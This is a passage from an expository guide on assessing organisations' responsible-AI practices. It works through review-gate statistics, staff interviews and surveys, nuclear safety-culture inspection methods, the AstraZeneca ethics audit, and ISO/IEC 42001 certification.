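Suppose the hiring-software company gives an assessor the outcomes of its 96 recorded reviews. The reviewers approved 90 features unchanged (93.75%), required changes to 5, and stopped 1, which shipped months later after a redesign. It would be easy to conclude that the reviewers sign whatever lands on their desks. But the same numbers could come from a company whose engineers take fairness seriously and fix problems before anyone reviews them:

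| | Rubber stamp | Faults fixed early |
|---|---|---|
| Features with a serious fault in the first design | 60 | 60 |
| Features that engineers fix before review | 0 | 54 |
| Faulty features that reach the reviewers | 60 | 6 |
| Share of those that the reviewers catch | 10% | 100% |
| Features changed or stopped | 6 | 6 |
| Faulty features approved | 54 | 0 |

The number of features that reviewers change or stop is the number of faulty features that arrive multiplied by the share the reviewers catch. The company reports only the result, 6, which could mean that reviewers caught 10% of 60 faulty features or all of 6. To distinguish these cases, the assessor has to measure at least one of the number of faulty features and the share caught.

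She can measure how many faults the engineers fixed by comparing early versions of a feature with the version they submitted, but she should also check why they changed it. If she reads 20 of the 90 files and finds 12 in which engineers ran the age comparison and altered the feature because of it, the early fixes are real.

The share of faulty features that reviewers catch is harder to see in the files, but she can estimate it with planted cases. Somebody outside the review team prepares ten features with known faults and submits them alongside the real ones. If the reviewers catch nine, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate is about 55% to nearly 100%. Given the six interventions, this means that between 6 and 11 faulty features reached them and they missed at most about five. If they catch only one of the ten, their true rate is probably below 45%, which means that at least 13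 faulty features reached them and they missed at least seven. Ten planted cases are therefore enough to distinguish the two explanations, but not to give a precise count.

The planted faults have to resemble real ones, and the reviewers must not be able to tell that they were planted. Some planted features should have no fault, because a reviewer who objects to everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The company also needs a reliable way to keep the faulty features from reaching customers, since reviewers may approve them.

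The time spent on a review is easier to check. A reviewer who approved eleven features on a Friday afternoon can't have examined them closely. The assessor should compare the time with the risk, because ten minutes may be enough for the meeting-time tool. She should also measure working time, since a review that was open for three weeks may have been in a queue for all but an hour.

Overrides can change what the figures mean. Suppose the reviewers first refused ten features, and the head of product overruled them on nine. If the company records only the final decision, those nine appear among the approvals, and strict reviewers look lenient. The assessor should ask for both the first and final decisions, and talk to the reviewers about any cases where the two differ.

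The approval rate also depends on which cases are in the 96. Another 24 releases have no review record, and if the riskiest projects are among them, the gate's statistics look better because those projects skipped it. The earlier sample suggests that about 19 of the 96 reviews are dated after release, so those approvals could not have held anything back. The sample also errs against the company, because the assessor built her list from products that shipped, which leaves out any feature that reviewers stopped for good. She needs a separate list of refused and abandoned projects, which may contain the best evidence in the company's favour.

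Complaints after release are another check on the reviews. If customers later found serious bias in eight of the 90 features that passed unchanged, the reviewers missed it, however long they spent on them. A lack of complaints is weaker evidence, because rejected applicants seldom know how the tool ranked anyone else.

### How teams get around a gate

The most common weakness of review gates is probably that they come too late. If a review takes place two days before launch, the sales team has already promised the feature and the engineers have moved on to other work. Rejecting the feature is then expensive and embarrassing, so reviewers are more likely to settle for a warning in the documentation. Adding an earlier review at the design stage makes it easier to change course. The assessor can check how many changes reviewers required at each stage. If all of them came early and none late,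 either the early review works very well or nobody dares to object at the end. Planted cases can help the assessor tell which.

A numerical threshold gives teams a reason to stay just below it. Suppose the company, to save time, reviewed only features that affect more than 10,000 applicants a year. A team with a feature for 24,000 could release it as three features for 8,000 each, all using the same model. The assessor might notice fourteen features with forecasts between 9,000 and 10,000 and only two between 10,000 and 11,000. This could have an innocent explanation, such as a standard contract size, but she should check how many people those fourteen features went on to affect. The company can make splitting pointless by applying the threshold to the total number of applicants affected by all features that share a model or a purpose.

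Pay and promotion can influence both product teams and reviewers. Allyn and Bond reported that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Zvika Krieger, the company's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told them that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have no incentive to put privacy first. When those teams assess their own projects, the people who lose most from a delay make the decision. Reviewers also have an incentive to rush if they are judged on how many cases they close. A company that wants faster reviews can measure how long projects wait for a reviewer to start, which shortens the queue without rewarding quick approvals.

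Staff also learn which answers lead to less work. Krieger said that some self-assessments at Meta had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. When asked whether a feature "makes decisions about people", the ranking tool's team can truthfully answer that it only makes recommendations, even though recruiters never look past the first page. Factual questions, such as how many applicants on the second page got an interview last month, are harder to answer misleadingly.

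If the system saves drafts, the assessor can look for teams that got a lighter review by changing an answer. She can also have someone with no stake in the launch fill in the questionnaire for a sample of projects, then compare those answers with the teams' own. Neither method will catch a team that knew from the start which answers lead to a lighter review, but new employees can often say who taught them to fill in the form and what they were told to avoid.

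## Interviewing staff, surveying them and observing their work

New employees can describe how somebody taught them in person to fill in the questionnaire, but probably nobody kept a record of the lesson. An assessor can learn about such unrecorded practices only by asking people or watching them work, and she has to check what people tell her as carefully as she would check a file.

### What staff know that records leave out

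The assessor can interview staff to learn how they understand a rule. The hypothetical hiring-software company counts a trial with one customer as shipping, so it requires a fairness review before any trial. She could ask six engineers separately whether a one-week trial with a friendly customer needs a review. If two say no, she has found a weakness, possibly before it has caused a release without a review.

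A completed form can hide a misunderstanding. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review of 161 empirical studies by Deng and colleagues, cites a study in which participants tried to reduce bias by removing or ignoring people's sex in the data. A team that did this could in good faith mark bias mitigation as done, although a model can often infer sex from other details. In another study, practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then picked some to justify the model. An assessor who asks a team why it chose a metric will usually find out within a minute or two whether the team understands it.

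Staff also know about instructions that nobody would put in a policy. According to the same review, some companies told employees to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful bias. Others discussed possible bias only in water-cooler chats. Staff also know what happened to the last person who objected to a release, and they learn more from that about whether objecting is safe than they could from a policy.

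### What researchers have learned by asking

Most of what researchers know about responsible AI in industry comes from asking people about it. Deng and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed studies from 2018 to August 2025 that collected evidence from people who work on AI in companies.

| Method | Papers, out of 161 | What it is best suited to finding out |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 106 | What people experience and how they explain it |
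| Surveys | 28 | How common an opinion is, if the respondents resemble the workforce |
| Workshops | 26 | How people in different roles work through a problem together |
| Contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people work and asks about it as they go | 3 | What people do, and why they think they do it |
| Controlled experiments | 2 | Whether a new tool or rule changes behaviour |

Some papers used several methods. The interview studies averaged 27 participants and the surveys 201, though survey sizes varied greatly.

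The review describes progress. Between 2019 and 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work until a researcher asked. In later studies, more developers could explain why these subjects mattered, even when ethics was not their job. Companies created dedicated roles, such as ethics specialists and policy analysts, and fairness testing became more routine. Early studies often found no documentation of responsible-AI work, while in some recent ones good documentation counted towards staff performance targets.

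More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies often give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners describe understaffed teams, deadlines that leave time only for superficial tests, and resistance from leaders when a check would cost money or delay a launch. These problems are worse at startups than at large companies.

An obstacle that people at different companies describe year after year is probably real. But finding weak support in three quarters of papers doesn't mean that three quarters of companies have it, and a paper may mention the problem without showing how bad it is. The growth in awareness is harder to interpret, because practitioners may partly have learned what to say about fairness. Most comparisons over time also use different people each time. Vaast's is better because she interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023,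 although the first interview may have made them more attentive. The collection includes only two experiments, so there is very little evidence on whether a checklist or a training course changes what people do. Deng and colleagues call for more long-term observation inside companies, but acknowledge that access is hard to get.

Five of the nine people who wrote the review work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies that met its criteria. They know the field well, but they are partly judging its progress and, for the five at Microsoft, their employer's industry. Their finding of weak support is less convenient for a large technology company, which makes it slightly more credible, though responsible-AI researchers would also benefit if companies spent more on the subject. The evidence is also narrow, because most of the reviewed papers examined older predictive systems,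 not generative AI, and only nine had participants from Asia.

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021), one of the earlier studies in the collection, shows who tends to give these interviews. It draws on interviews with 26 practitioners from 19 organisations, mostly held in late 2019. Eleven did their responsible-AI work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and some had trouble fitting it into their performance evaluations. Many said colleagues could treat the subject as a "taboo topic". One participant circulated screenshots of bad algorithmic results to win support. Some of the 26 had left their organisations by October 2020.

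Meyerson called employees like these "tempered radicals", people who push their employer to change through small, persistent steps. Rakova and colleagues, citing Metcalf, Moss and boyd, point out that they want to change an organisation that also controls their careers. An assessor should talk to them because they know where the problems are, but they also have reasons to exaggerate. They may describe the company as careless if they want a bigger budget, or describe the ethics programme as a success if their promotion depends on it.

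### How nuclear inspectors assess a culture

Nuclear regulators publish detailed methods for finding out whether an organisation acts on its values. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, issued its current guidance for one such assessment in April 2025. It defines safety culture as the core values and behaviours that result when leaders and staff are committed to putting safety above competing goals. Inspectors use the method after a plant has had performance problems, and it works roughly like this:

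1. They read minutes, budgets, training records, earlier culture assessments and a sample of staff appraisals, looking for signs of how the plant weighs safety against production.
2. They pick interviewees at random from staff lists. They aim for about 20% of workers and supervisors in the groups closest to the problem and 10% in other major groups, plus every head of a group and the managers above them.
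3. At least two assessors independently collect information from each group, and they examine each trait of the culture with at least two methods.
4. They watch people work. If observation is the main source for a trait, they plan to watch at least 25 activities in a week, and if it only supplements other methods, 15 may be enough.
5. They compare the results. The guidance calls an insight valid when different methods agree and reliable when different assessors agree.

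Inspectors may not consider a single interviewee's statement unless another source supports it. They also disregard low morale unless it contributes significantly to weaknesses in the safety culture. The rule about morale is useful for assessing AI teams too, since an engineer who is unhappy with her pay can still be careful about privacy.

Under a related Nuclear Regulatory Commission procedure, inspectors check an assessment that a plant has commissioned by holding their own interviews and focus groups with staff. An assessor who receives a flattering staff survey from an AI company could do the same with a handful of employees.

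The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016) uses similar methods for a different purpose. It combines documents, questionnaires, interviews, observation and focus groups to help an organisation learn rather than to find faults. People may speak more freely on those terms, but an outsider who has to decide whether to trust the organisation still needs to hear about the faults.

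The method does not transfer perfectly to AI companies. Nuclear inspectors work for a regulator, while someone assessing an AI company often needs its permission to talk to staff. The inspectors also have an agreed list of traits and one overriding priority, whereas an AI team has to balance several values. Sincere people can disagree about what each value requires, as the practitioners working against human trafficking did over privacy.

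### Choosing interviewees and protecting them

Suppose 60 people build the hiring-software company's AI features. At the higher nuclear rate of 20%, the assessor should interview 12 of them, plus the managers responsible for those people. She needs a complete staff list, including contractors, and should draw the names herself. Neither the head of product nor the person who runs the ethics programme must choose them, as the latter would probably think of the most enthusiastic colleagues. If someone is on holiday, the assessor should draw a replacement, and if a different person turns up, she should ask why.

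A random sample can easily miss a rare but important experience. If three of the 60 suffered for raising a concern, a random 12 will include none of them about half the time. The assessor should therefore also choose some people deliberately, such as an engineer whose objection is in the files, a reviewer whom the head of product overruled, and somebody who left recently. Data annotators, who label the examples that a model learns from, are easy to forget because they often work for another firm. Deng and colleagues report that annotators have few ways to raise concerns about the guidelines they follow. The assessor should report these extra interviews separately, because the people chosen for them don't represent the workforce.

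She should promise only as much confidentiality as she can provide. NRC assessors tell participants that they will avoid attributing information to individuals as far as possible, but that a detail about an event may identify someone who was the only person involved. Group interviews are a poor choice for sensitive subjects because colleagues hear every answer. When the NRC holds them for ordinary staff, it asks any supervisors to leave.

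At a company of 60, the interviews should be one-to-one, with no manager or company lawyer present. The assessor should keep her notes outside the company's systems and ask before she uses a story that could identify someone. Rakova and colleagues recorded only 11 of their 26 interviews, and several participants asked to check the notes to make sure they couldn't be identified. Colleagues will still notice who is interviewed, but this reveals less if the assessor also interviews people about something harmless, such as how releases work.

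### Asking about events

Almost anyone can say that fairness matters. It is harder to invent a particular Tuesday, especially when a colleague or a file may contradict it. The assessor should therefore turn questions about belief into questions about events:

| Instead of asking | Ask |
|---|---|
| Do you care about fairness? | When did a fairness concern last delay a release, and what happened next? |
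| Can people here object to a release? | Who last objected, who answered, and how has that person fared since? |
| Do you understand the review rule? | Did the last trial you worked on need a review? Why, or why not? |
| Does management take this seriously? | What did your last appraisal say about it? |

The assessor should ask about the last concern that delayed a release, because otherwise people choose their best story. She should then ask who else was there, what changed and where she might find evidence of it. If the interviewee can't remember such a concern, she should ask what he has worked on. He may have joined recently, or he may build a low-risk feature, such as one that suggests meeting times.

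The NRC's assessors ask good questions about stopping work: whether the interviewee personally has the authority to stop a job, whether she used it or considered using it in the past year, how colleagues and managers reacted, and whether she would do it again. If she says that everyone supported her but that she wouldn't do it again, the second answer is probably the more honest one.

Rakova and colleagues asked two similarly useful questions about pay and appraisals, namely what the system is supposed to encourage and what it actually encourages. An engineer at the hiring-software company might answer that it is supposed to encourage quality but actually encourages shipping by Friday.

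### Four ways that interviews mislead

If the assessor introduces herself as a fairness auditor, interviewees will talk about fairness because people like to be helpful. She can instead ask them to describe an ordinary release, from the first idea to the first customer, and note whether they mention the review before she does. Similarly, when NRC assessors ask where someone would raise a safety issue, they know the available channels but don't name them.

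Staff who are frightened leave things out of interviews. Rakova and colleagues noticed some interviewees' voices change when the conversation turned to accountability or ethical tensions. The best remedy is to run an anonymous survey alongside the interviews. Suppose a quarter of the 60 staff say in the survey that they would be afraid to object. The chance that 12 randomly chosen interviewees would include none of them is only about 2%. If none of the 12 mentions any fear, some of them are probably keeping quiet, and the assessor should give more weight to the survey.

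Employees who volunteer for an interview often care more about responsible AI than their colleagues do. Suppose 20 out of 100 employees care strongly about it, and half of those 20 volunteer, compared with 10% of the other 80. The assessor gets 18 volunteers, of whom 10, or 56%, care strongly. She would conclude that most of the company is committed when only a fifth of it is. Drawing names at random removes most of this bias, as long as few people decline. Rakova and colleagues found participants by asking earlier ones to recommend others, which is a sensible way to reach people who discuss a taboo topic but doesn't reliably show how typical they are.

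The last problem is that staff may have rehearsed their answers. A company can legitimately tell staff before an assessment what the interviews are for, and the NRC itself asks plants to help distribute such a message. But if four engineers all say that fairness is "embedded in our DNA", somebody has given them a script. The assessor should ask to see the briefing, and then ask about details it wouldn't contain, such as who argued with whom about the age comparison. She can also ask two people separately about the same meeting. Small differences, such as over who spoke first, are normal and less suspicious than identical accounts.

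### Surveys and reporting channels

Surveys reach more people than interviews and can be anonymous, but the assessor can't ask follow-up questions. The results also depend on who replies. If 45 of the 60 staff respond and 36 say they feel safe raising a concern, the company will report 80%. The true share could be as low as 60% if none of the other 15 feels safe, or as high as 85% if all do. The assessor should also avoid publishing results for very small teams, because a manager with three engineers can guess who gave a negative answer.

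It helps to interview a few people before writing the survey. Shaw describes how academics working with Britain's nuclear regulator started with a model of safety culture that had six dimensions and 20 sub-dimensions, then interviewed staff and contractors at eight organisations to develop the survey questions. Five short conversations would be enough for the hiring-software company to learn whether its engineers know what "responsible-AI concern" means.

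One common mistake is to ask only whether people feel safe speaking up. England's National Health Service also asks its staff whether they believe the organisation will act. The National Guardian's Office's *Speaking up in healthcare* (2025) reports that 71.5% felt safe raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but only 56.8% believed their organisation would act on concerns about patient safety. For concerns of any kind, the figures were 61.8% and 49.5%. A hospital with these results could truthfully report that most staff feel safe raising any concern, even though only about half believe it would act.

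The newer survey, from 2025, suggests that a lack of feedback is a reason. Patient Safety Learning, a British charity, reports that 38.98% of respondents did not agree that they receive feedback about changes made after reported errors and near misses. People who never hear back may assume that nothing happened, even when something did. A company can easily fix this by telling people what it did with their reports, and an assessor can easily check whether it does.

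The number of reports is a poor measure on its own. If the company's internal channel received three reports last year, that could mean that there was little to report or that people didn't trust the channel. The survey can ask whether people had a concern in the past year and what they did about it. Suppose 12 of the 45 respondents had a concern and only three reported it through the channel. Some of the other nine may have settled the matter with their manager, which is fine. Others may have decided that reporting wasn't worth the trouble, and the assessor needs to know how many did.

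She can trace who read each of the three reports that did arrive, how soon that person replied and what changed. If the reporter agrees, she can also compare their appraisals from before and after the report. If someone was rated "excellent" for four years and then "not a team player" two months after reporting a biased feature, the change deserves a closer look.

The European Union has adopted several of these indicators for the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits companies that sign it to promoting a "healthy risk culture" and lists seven examples of indicators. One is that anonymous surveys find staff comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks, aware of the channels for raising them and familiar with the company's safety framework. Another is that staff actively use internal reporting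 channels and the company acts appropriately on the reports. The others cover the tone that leaders set, open challenge of decisions, incentives and independence, yearly reminders of the whistleblower policy, and a ban on retaliation.

The list is sensible because it pairs how staff feel with what the company does. Its definition of retaliation includes bad appraisals and hostile working conditions as well as dismissal, which gives an assessor reason to check what happened to people after they spoke up. But these are examples, and the Code sets no pass mark, so a company whose survey found 55% of staff comfortable could argue that this was healthy. The retaliation clause is also narrow. It concerns people who publish information about systemic risks or give it to the authorities, and doesn't expressly mention an engineer who only complains to her manager.

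The Code is voluntary, because companies can show in other ways that they meet the AI Act's requirements. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission was due to begin enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The safety chapter applies only to the few companies whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The hiring-software company isn't one of them, but it could copy the survey questions for free. The chairs who led the chapter's drafting wanted more protection for whistleblowers than company channels provide. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they recommended a channel that allows anonymous communication and gives whistleblowers the same rights as the external channels in EU member states do.

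### Watching a review

Interviews and surveys give the assessor only people's own accounts of their work, so she can learn more by observing it. Even if the company reviewed all 120 AI features it releases each year, it would hold only two or three reviews a week. Observing 15 would take six or seven weeks, but she can reach that number sooner by including design meetings, where engineers make many of the important choices.

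The NRC recommends a checklist of no more than 15 items, because a longer one distracts the observer. Its assessors may count how often managers mention deadlines compared with safety. For the fairness review, useful items would be whether anyone asks for results by group, whether a junior person disagrees with a senior one, and whether anyone mentions the launch date before the reviewers have decided. Two observers should first watch a few meetings together and compare their answers, since one may record a remark as a disagreement and the other as a question.

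People behave better when someone is watching, and they may save awkward subjects for later. The assessor can partly correct for this by comparing the meetings she attends with the calendar and the review log. If reviews took ten minutes all spring but take 45 when she attends, the spring reviews were probably less thorough than the ones she observed.

### Comparing twelve accounts with the records

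Suppose the assessor interviews the 12 people whose names she drew, and eight describe a fairness review in the past year that changed a feature. She writes down each account before she opens the files, so that the files can't influence her notes. She then looks for a dated record of the same feature and change, and finds a matching record for five of the eight accounts.

Those five matches are good evidence if the records existed before anyone announced the interviews and the company hadn't shown them to the staff. An engineer would be unlikely to guess the right feature, month and change. But some of the five accounts may describe the same review. If three people described the ranking tool and the other two each described a different feature, the assessor has confirmed three reviews. The company's records list six features that reviewers changed or stopped, so the interviews support half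 of them.

The total of eight is harder to explain. If two people built each of those six features, at most 12 of the 60 staff saw a review change something they had worked on, so the assessor should expect only about two such people among the 12 she interviews. She therefore has to ask who was there and who only heard the story. If most of the eight were retelling a famous argument about the ranking tool, their accounts still show that staff talk about the review, but they aren't further evidence that it works. The records may also have missed some changes, which the accounts that match no record could help her find.

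In one of those three, an engineer says that a reviewer phoned and persuaded her team to stop using postcodes. The file records the feature as "approved unchanged". The version history shows that the postcodes disappeared two days before the team submitted the feature, and the reviewer, asked separately, remembers the call. The engineer's account is probably right, which would mean the review had more effect than the file records. The second account concerns one of the 24 releases with no review record. The feature did change before release, but nothing shows why, so the assessor should treat that account as unresolved. In the third, a manager credits the review with a change that engineers had made a month earlier after a customer complained. He may simply have misremembered, but his account can't count in the company's favour.

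The assessor can report that reviews changed at least three features, that a fourth change is likely and that the files understate what reviewers do. She shouldn't report that "two thirds of staff have seen a review change a product", because with 12 interviews, the 95% confidence interval for eight positive answers runs from about 35% to 90%, even before she removes the people who were repeating a story they had heard.

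She should also go back to the four people who described no such review. Their answers mean little if they work on different products and had no serious faults to fix. But if all four belong to the same team, and that team built most of the 24 features that lack a review record, she should look at that team next.

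## Commissioning an audit of the organisation

An assessor can select her own interviewees and open any file only if she was hired on those terms. An organisation that wants to be checked against its own values can commission an ethics-based audit, set up an internal audit department or apply for a certificate. These options differ in what the auditor can see and how far an outsider can rely on the result.

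### AstraZeneca's principles and the audit of 2021

The drug company AstraZeneca commissioned an ethics-based audit in 2021, which Mökander and Floridi (2022) describe in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*. The company employed more than 76,000 people and already used AI to read medical images, sort reports of side effects and search for new drugs. In November 2020, after more than six months spent agreeing on them, it published principles stating that its use of data and AI should be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and "human-centric and socially beneficial". Its business areas operate independently, so each could apply the principles in its own way as long as it kept to the published text.

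The company supported this work centrally. It wrote a compliance document breaking each principle into more concrete statements, and an online playbook to guide staff through developing, testing and deploying AI. It set up a resolution board to review high-risk uses and an internal service to advise projects. Finally, it commissioned an audit. About four full-time staff coordinated the implementation during 2020 and 2021.

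Some statements in the compliance document were testable, such as the one that humans oversee AI systems. Others would be hard to violate, such as the company's statement under fairness that "we endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets".

The audit took place in the last quarter of 2021 and lasted 14 weeks. AstraZeneca's internal audit department coordinated it, and an outside professional services firm carried it out. A non-disclosure agreement prevents the researchers from naming the firm. The auditors examined the company's overall governance, then selected projects in more depth. They interviewed decision-makers and read a sample of documents. They asked open questions, such as what evidence could show that a system was fair, rather than using a yes/no checklist. Some staff were surprised that the auditors did not review source code, datasets or model outputs in detail, and one said,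 "I don't see what this has to do with AI."

Mökander and Floridi observed AstraZeneca's audit but did not conduct it. Over 12 months they joined weekly meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people, for one to two hours at a time. Those interviews are evidence of what it is like to prepare for and undergo an audit, but not of how well AstraZeneca followed its principles. The audit was for the company's own decision-makers, and the article doesn't include the auditors' verdict.

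AstraZeneca also funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, which the University of Oxford administered. He and Floridi disclose this, acknowledge that such ties can create pressure to report good news, and state that their research was independent. Much of what they report is mildly embarrassing for the company, which makes their account more credible. But they got their access through the same relationship and might have found it harder to publish something seriously damaging.

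### What made the audit difficult

AstraZeneca struggled to decide which systems the principles covered. One manager objected that their team did no AI projects, only large-scale analysis with statistical techniques that had long been standard. The internal auditors worried that a narrow definition would let risks go unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians worried that a broad one would add bureaucracy to well-established systems.

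The company avoided the argument by listing examples in its playbook. The rules covered an automated test that helps assign patients to the arms of a clinical trial, but not a statistical test that a researcher runs while analysing data. This distinction is sensible because the trial test affects what happens to a person. The company then rated each covered system as low, medium or high risk.

A manager can use a list of examples to classify a system, but not to find out how many systems the company has. AstraZeneca had no complete inventory, so the auditors relied on the business to identify and select the projects they examined in depth.

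Letting managers choose the sample probably weakens the audit as evidence more than the absence of code does. In the hypothetical hiring-software company, 24 of 120 releases have no record of a fairness review. If an auditor picks ten releases at random, the sample has about a 90% chance of including at least one of those 24. If the head of product picks the ten, the sample could easily include none. AstraZeneca's managers may have chosen fairly, but a reader cannot check.

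Business areas also understood risk differently. Many employees in research and development worked with patients or their data and typically thought of risks to patients. People in the commercial function usually thought of financial or contractual risks. Because the level of scrutiny depended on the risk rating, two areas could have treated similar systems differently without either ignoring the rules. Mökander and Floridi suggest checking legal compliance with the same procedure everywhere, but adapting the open-ended questions about risk to each area.

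Embedding the principles took about a year after their publication, and even during the audit, "pockets of the organisation" were unaware of the compliance document. People who haven't read the document can still behave well, especially in a drug company with older rules on safety and data, but an auditor can't credit the document for their behaviour.

Neither AstraZeneca nor the auditors could fully see how suppliers had trained their systems. When the auditors asked about the training data for one system, a participant replied that an external partner held it and that attempts to get access had failed. If a company applies its rules less strictly to suppliers than to its own teams, a team with a risky project has a reason to buy the system from outside. Mökander and Floridi recommend adding ethical criteria to the existing purchasing process.

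The prospect of the audit also changed the organisation. Managers talked to their teams about the principles, and business areas built controls so that they would have something to show the auditors. These changes may have been one of the audit's main benefits for AstraZeneca, but they make the findings harder to interpret, because the auditors saw a company that had prepared for them. One employee worried that preparing for the audit was taking attention away from doing the right thing.

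### What a process audit can claim

AstraZeneca bought a process audit, which examines how an organisation works rather than how its software behaves. According to Mökander and Floridi, such an audit can verify claims about a company's quality management, including whether its procedures are sound and whether people follow them. It requires less access to trade secrets than a code review, and it can improve systems not yet built. But without a technical component, it is "fundamentally unable" to verify claims about the effects self-learning systems may have over time.

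At the hiring-software company, a process audit could show that a reviewer compares results by age before each release, but not that the ranking tool treats older applicants fairly. Mökander and Floridi did not measure whether the AstraZeneca audit changed the behaviour of any AI system. The case is therefore much better evidence that a large company can carry out such an audit than that the audit protects anyone.

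An audit that examines only the product can miss problems. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with drugs and nuclear power, where inspectors oversee the whole design process because nobody can tell from the finished product alone whether it is safe. Tampering with training data, for example, may leave no visible trace in the final model.

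An organisation can also have sound processes on paper and still suffer a serious technical failure. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and incident-handling policies but left known vulnerabilities unpatched. Attackers exploited them in 2017, causing a large data breach. An auditor who read only the policies could have given the company a good report.

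### Four kinds of information

How much an auditor can conclude depends on what information she sees. Gomez and colleagues sort this information into four kinds in their December 2025 proposal for companies that build the most advanced AI models. They took the categories from earlier work by Homewood and others on outside reviews of safety frameworks. The examples below apply these categories to the hiring-software company.

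| Information | Example | What it helps an auditor judge | Security risk of sharing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation chart, board minutes, fairness policy | Who is supposed to decide | Low |
| Procedural | Instructions for the fairness review, system documentation | Whether the control is well designed | Moderate |
| Operational | Staff interviews, walkthroughs, incident records | Whether people follow the control | Medium to high |
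| Technical | Logs, test results, code, the trained model | Whether the software behaves as the company claims | Highest |

AstraZeneca's auditors had policies, procedures and interviews, but little technical information. They still found that some staff had never heard of the compliance document. Without the interviews, they would have learned that the document existed and perhaps assumed that everyone had read it.

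Gomez and colleagues have in mind companies for which sharing technical information is dangerous, because a thief who obtained the weights of a very capable model could do great harm. They suggest letting auditors work in a secure room, for a limited time and under monitoring. The hiring-software company should take similar precautions to protect applicants' personal data and some trade secrets, but it has less reason to refuse access altogether.

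Auditors can offer reasonable assurance, which is a high level of confidence, or limited assurance, which is lower. If a company withholds information that the auditor needs, Gomez and colleagues say the auditor should offer only limited assurance and explain how the gap affects the conclusions. An audit report is therefore hard to rely on if it doesn't list what the auditor asked for and didn't get.

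### Internal audit, outside audit and certification

An internal audit department is part of the company but reports to the board, not to the managers it examines. Banks and listed companies commonly have one. Gomez and colleagues argue that AI developers should also use internal audit to check their safety controls. Their paper analyses design options without testing them, so it can't show how well such a department would resist pressure from an executive who wants to move quickly.

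| | Internal audit | Commissioned outside audit | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Depends on a direct line to the board, and outsiders may still think the company is marking its own homework | Usually greater, unless the firm also sells the company advice | The client pays, but the certifier may not advise it on managing AI |
| Access | Widest, because sensitive material stays inside the company | Whatever the contract allows | Whatever the client shares, if the certifier considers it sufficient |
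| Cost | Permanent salaries and the time it takes to build a team | A concentrated effort, which at AstraZeneca took around 2,000 person-hours | Fees and preparation, followed by regular repeat audits |

Manheim and colleagues are more critical of internal audit, which they think "easily becomes safety-washing". They prefer outside audits but argue that these need credible standards, which an independent board should write and update. They also doubt that the industry can credibly write the standards or perform the audits itself. Both papers can be right, since an internal auditor may know where the problems are and still be unable to convince a customer that she reported them all.

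A company can combine the two approaches through what Gomez and colleagues call co-sourcing, in which an internal head of audit decides what to examine and brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. They think this offers the best balance of independence, expertise and security but requires more coordination. A company can also change its arrangement as it grows. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit completely in 2018, later shared the work with an outside firm, and did most of it in-house by 2024. A company with 60 people building AI features might start with one employee who reports to the board and hires a specialist for a few weeks a year.

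An auditor's independence can conflict with her usefulness. Mökander and Floridi found that the most fruitful moments came when the auditors and AstraZeneca's experts discussed how to measure a model's properties, and they recommend that auditors collaborate with managers and developers. But an auditor who helps design a fairness test one year will be judging her own work the next. A company can hire one firm to advise and another to judge. If it can afford only one, it should decide whether it needs advice or an independent judgement.

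### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to direct its AI work. It covers leadership, planning, operation, evaluation and improvement (*CEDAR-42001*, 2026), and an annex lists reference controls. The organisation records which controls it applies in a statement of applicability.

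Certification is voluntary. A certifier normally audits in two stages, first checking the documents and whether the organisation is ready, then checking whether the system works in practice. Schellman, a certifier, schedules the second stage one to nine months after the first, according to its *ISO Certification Services Processes*. Certificates typically last three years, with annual surveillance audits in between, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026).

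The auditor works from samples, and the audit team explains this to the client at the opening meeting, according to a presentation by Italy's accreditation body on the 2011 edition of the general rules (Accredia, 2011). If a client does the same work in several places, the certifier may visit only some of them, but another accreditation body, IAS (2021), requires the certifier to document its reasons for the sampling plan. At the hiring-software company, the auditor might read ten impact assessments, check the training of three reviewers and ask an engineer to walk her through a release, but she would not have to find out whether the ranking tool is fair.

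The auditor might never see the code. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) sets rules for the bodies that certify organisations to the AI standard. Before the audit, the client must tell the certifier which information it can't make available, such as source code or raw data. The certifier then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without that information. If it can't, the audit can't go ahead until the client arranges access.

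A certificate therefore confirms that the organisation has a documented and audited process for identifying and treating AI risks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that it does not confirm that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair, although it can help a company show in court that it took due care. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) adds that a certified company does not automatically comply with the EU's AI Act. Under ISO's rules, the certificate must state that it does not authorise the holder to label products, processes or services. The hiring-software company could tell customers that its management system is certified, but it couldn't put a certification badge on the ranking tool.

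The certificate is also weak evidence of a team's values, because the standard leaves much of their content to the organisation. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* notes that the definition of an unacceptable risk has to come from context, contracts or the law. The hiring-software company could allow a gap of five or fifteen percentage points between age groups and run an orderly process for either. Its staff could also follow that process while thinking it pointless. The startup whose developers put formal risk management in a corner labelled "Money Pit" already held this certificate.

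A reader also needs to check what the certificate covers. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced in November 2024 that it had obtained accredited certification for four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. A customer who used a different AWS service could not rely on that announcement. A year later, AWS reported that its first surveillance audit had produced no findings. That is good news about the management system, but it doesn't mean auditors found no bias in the four services.

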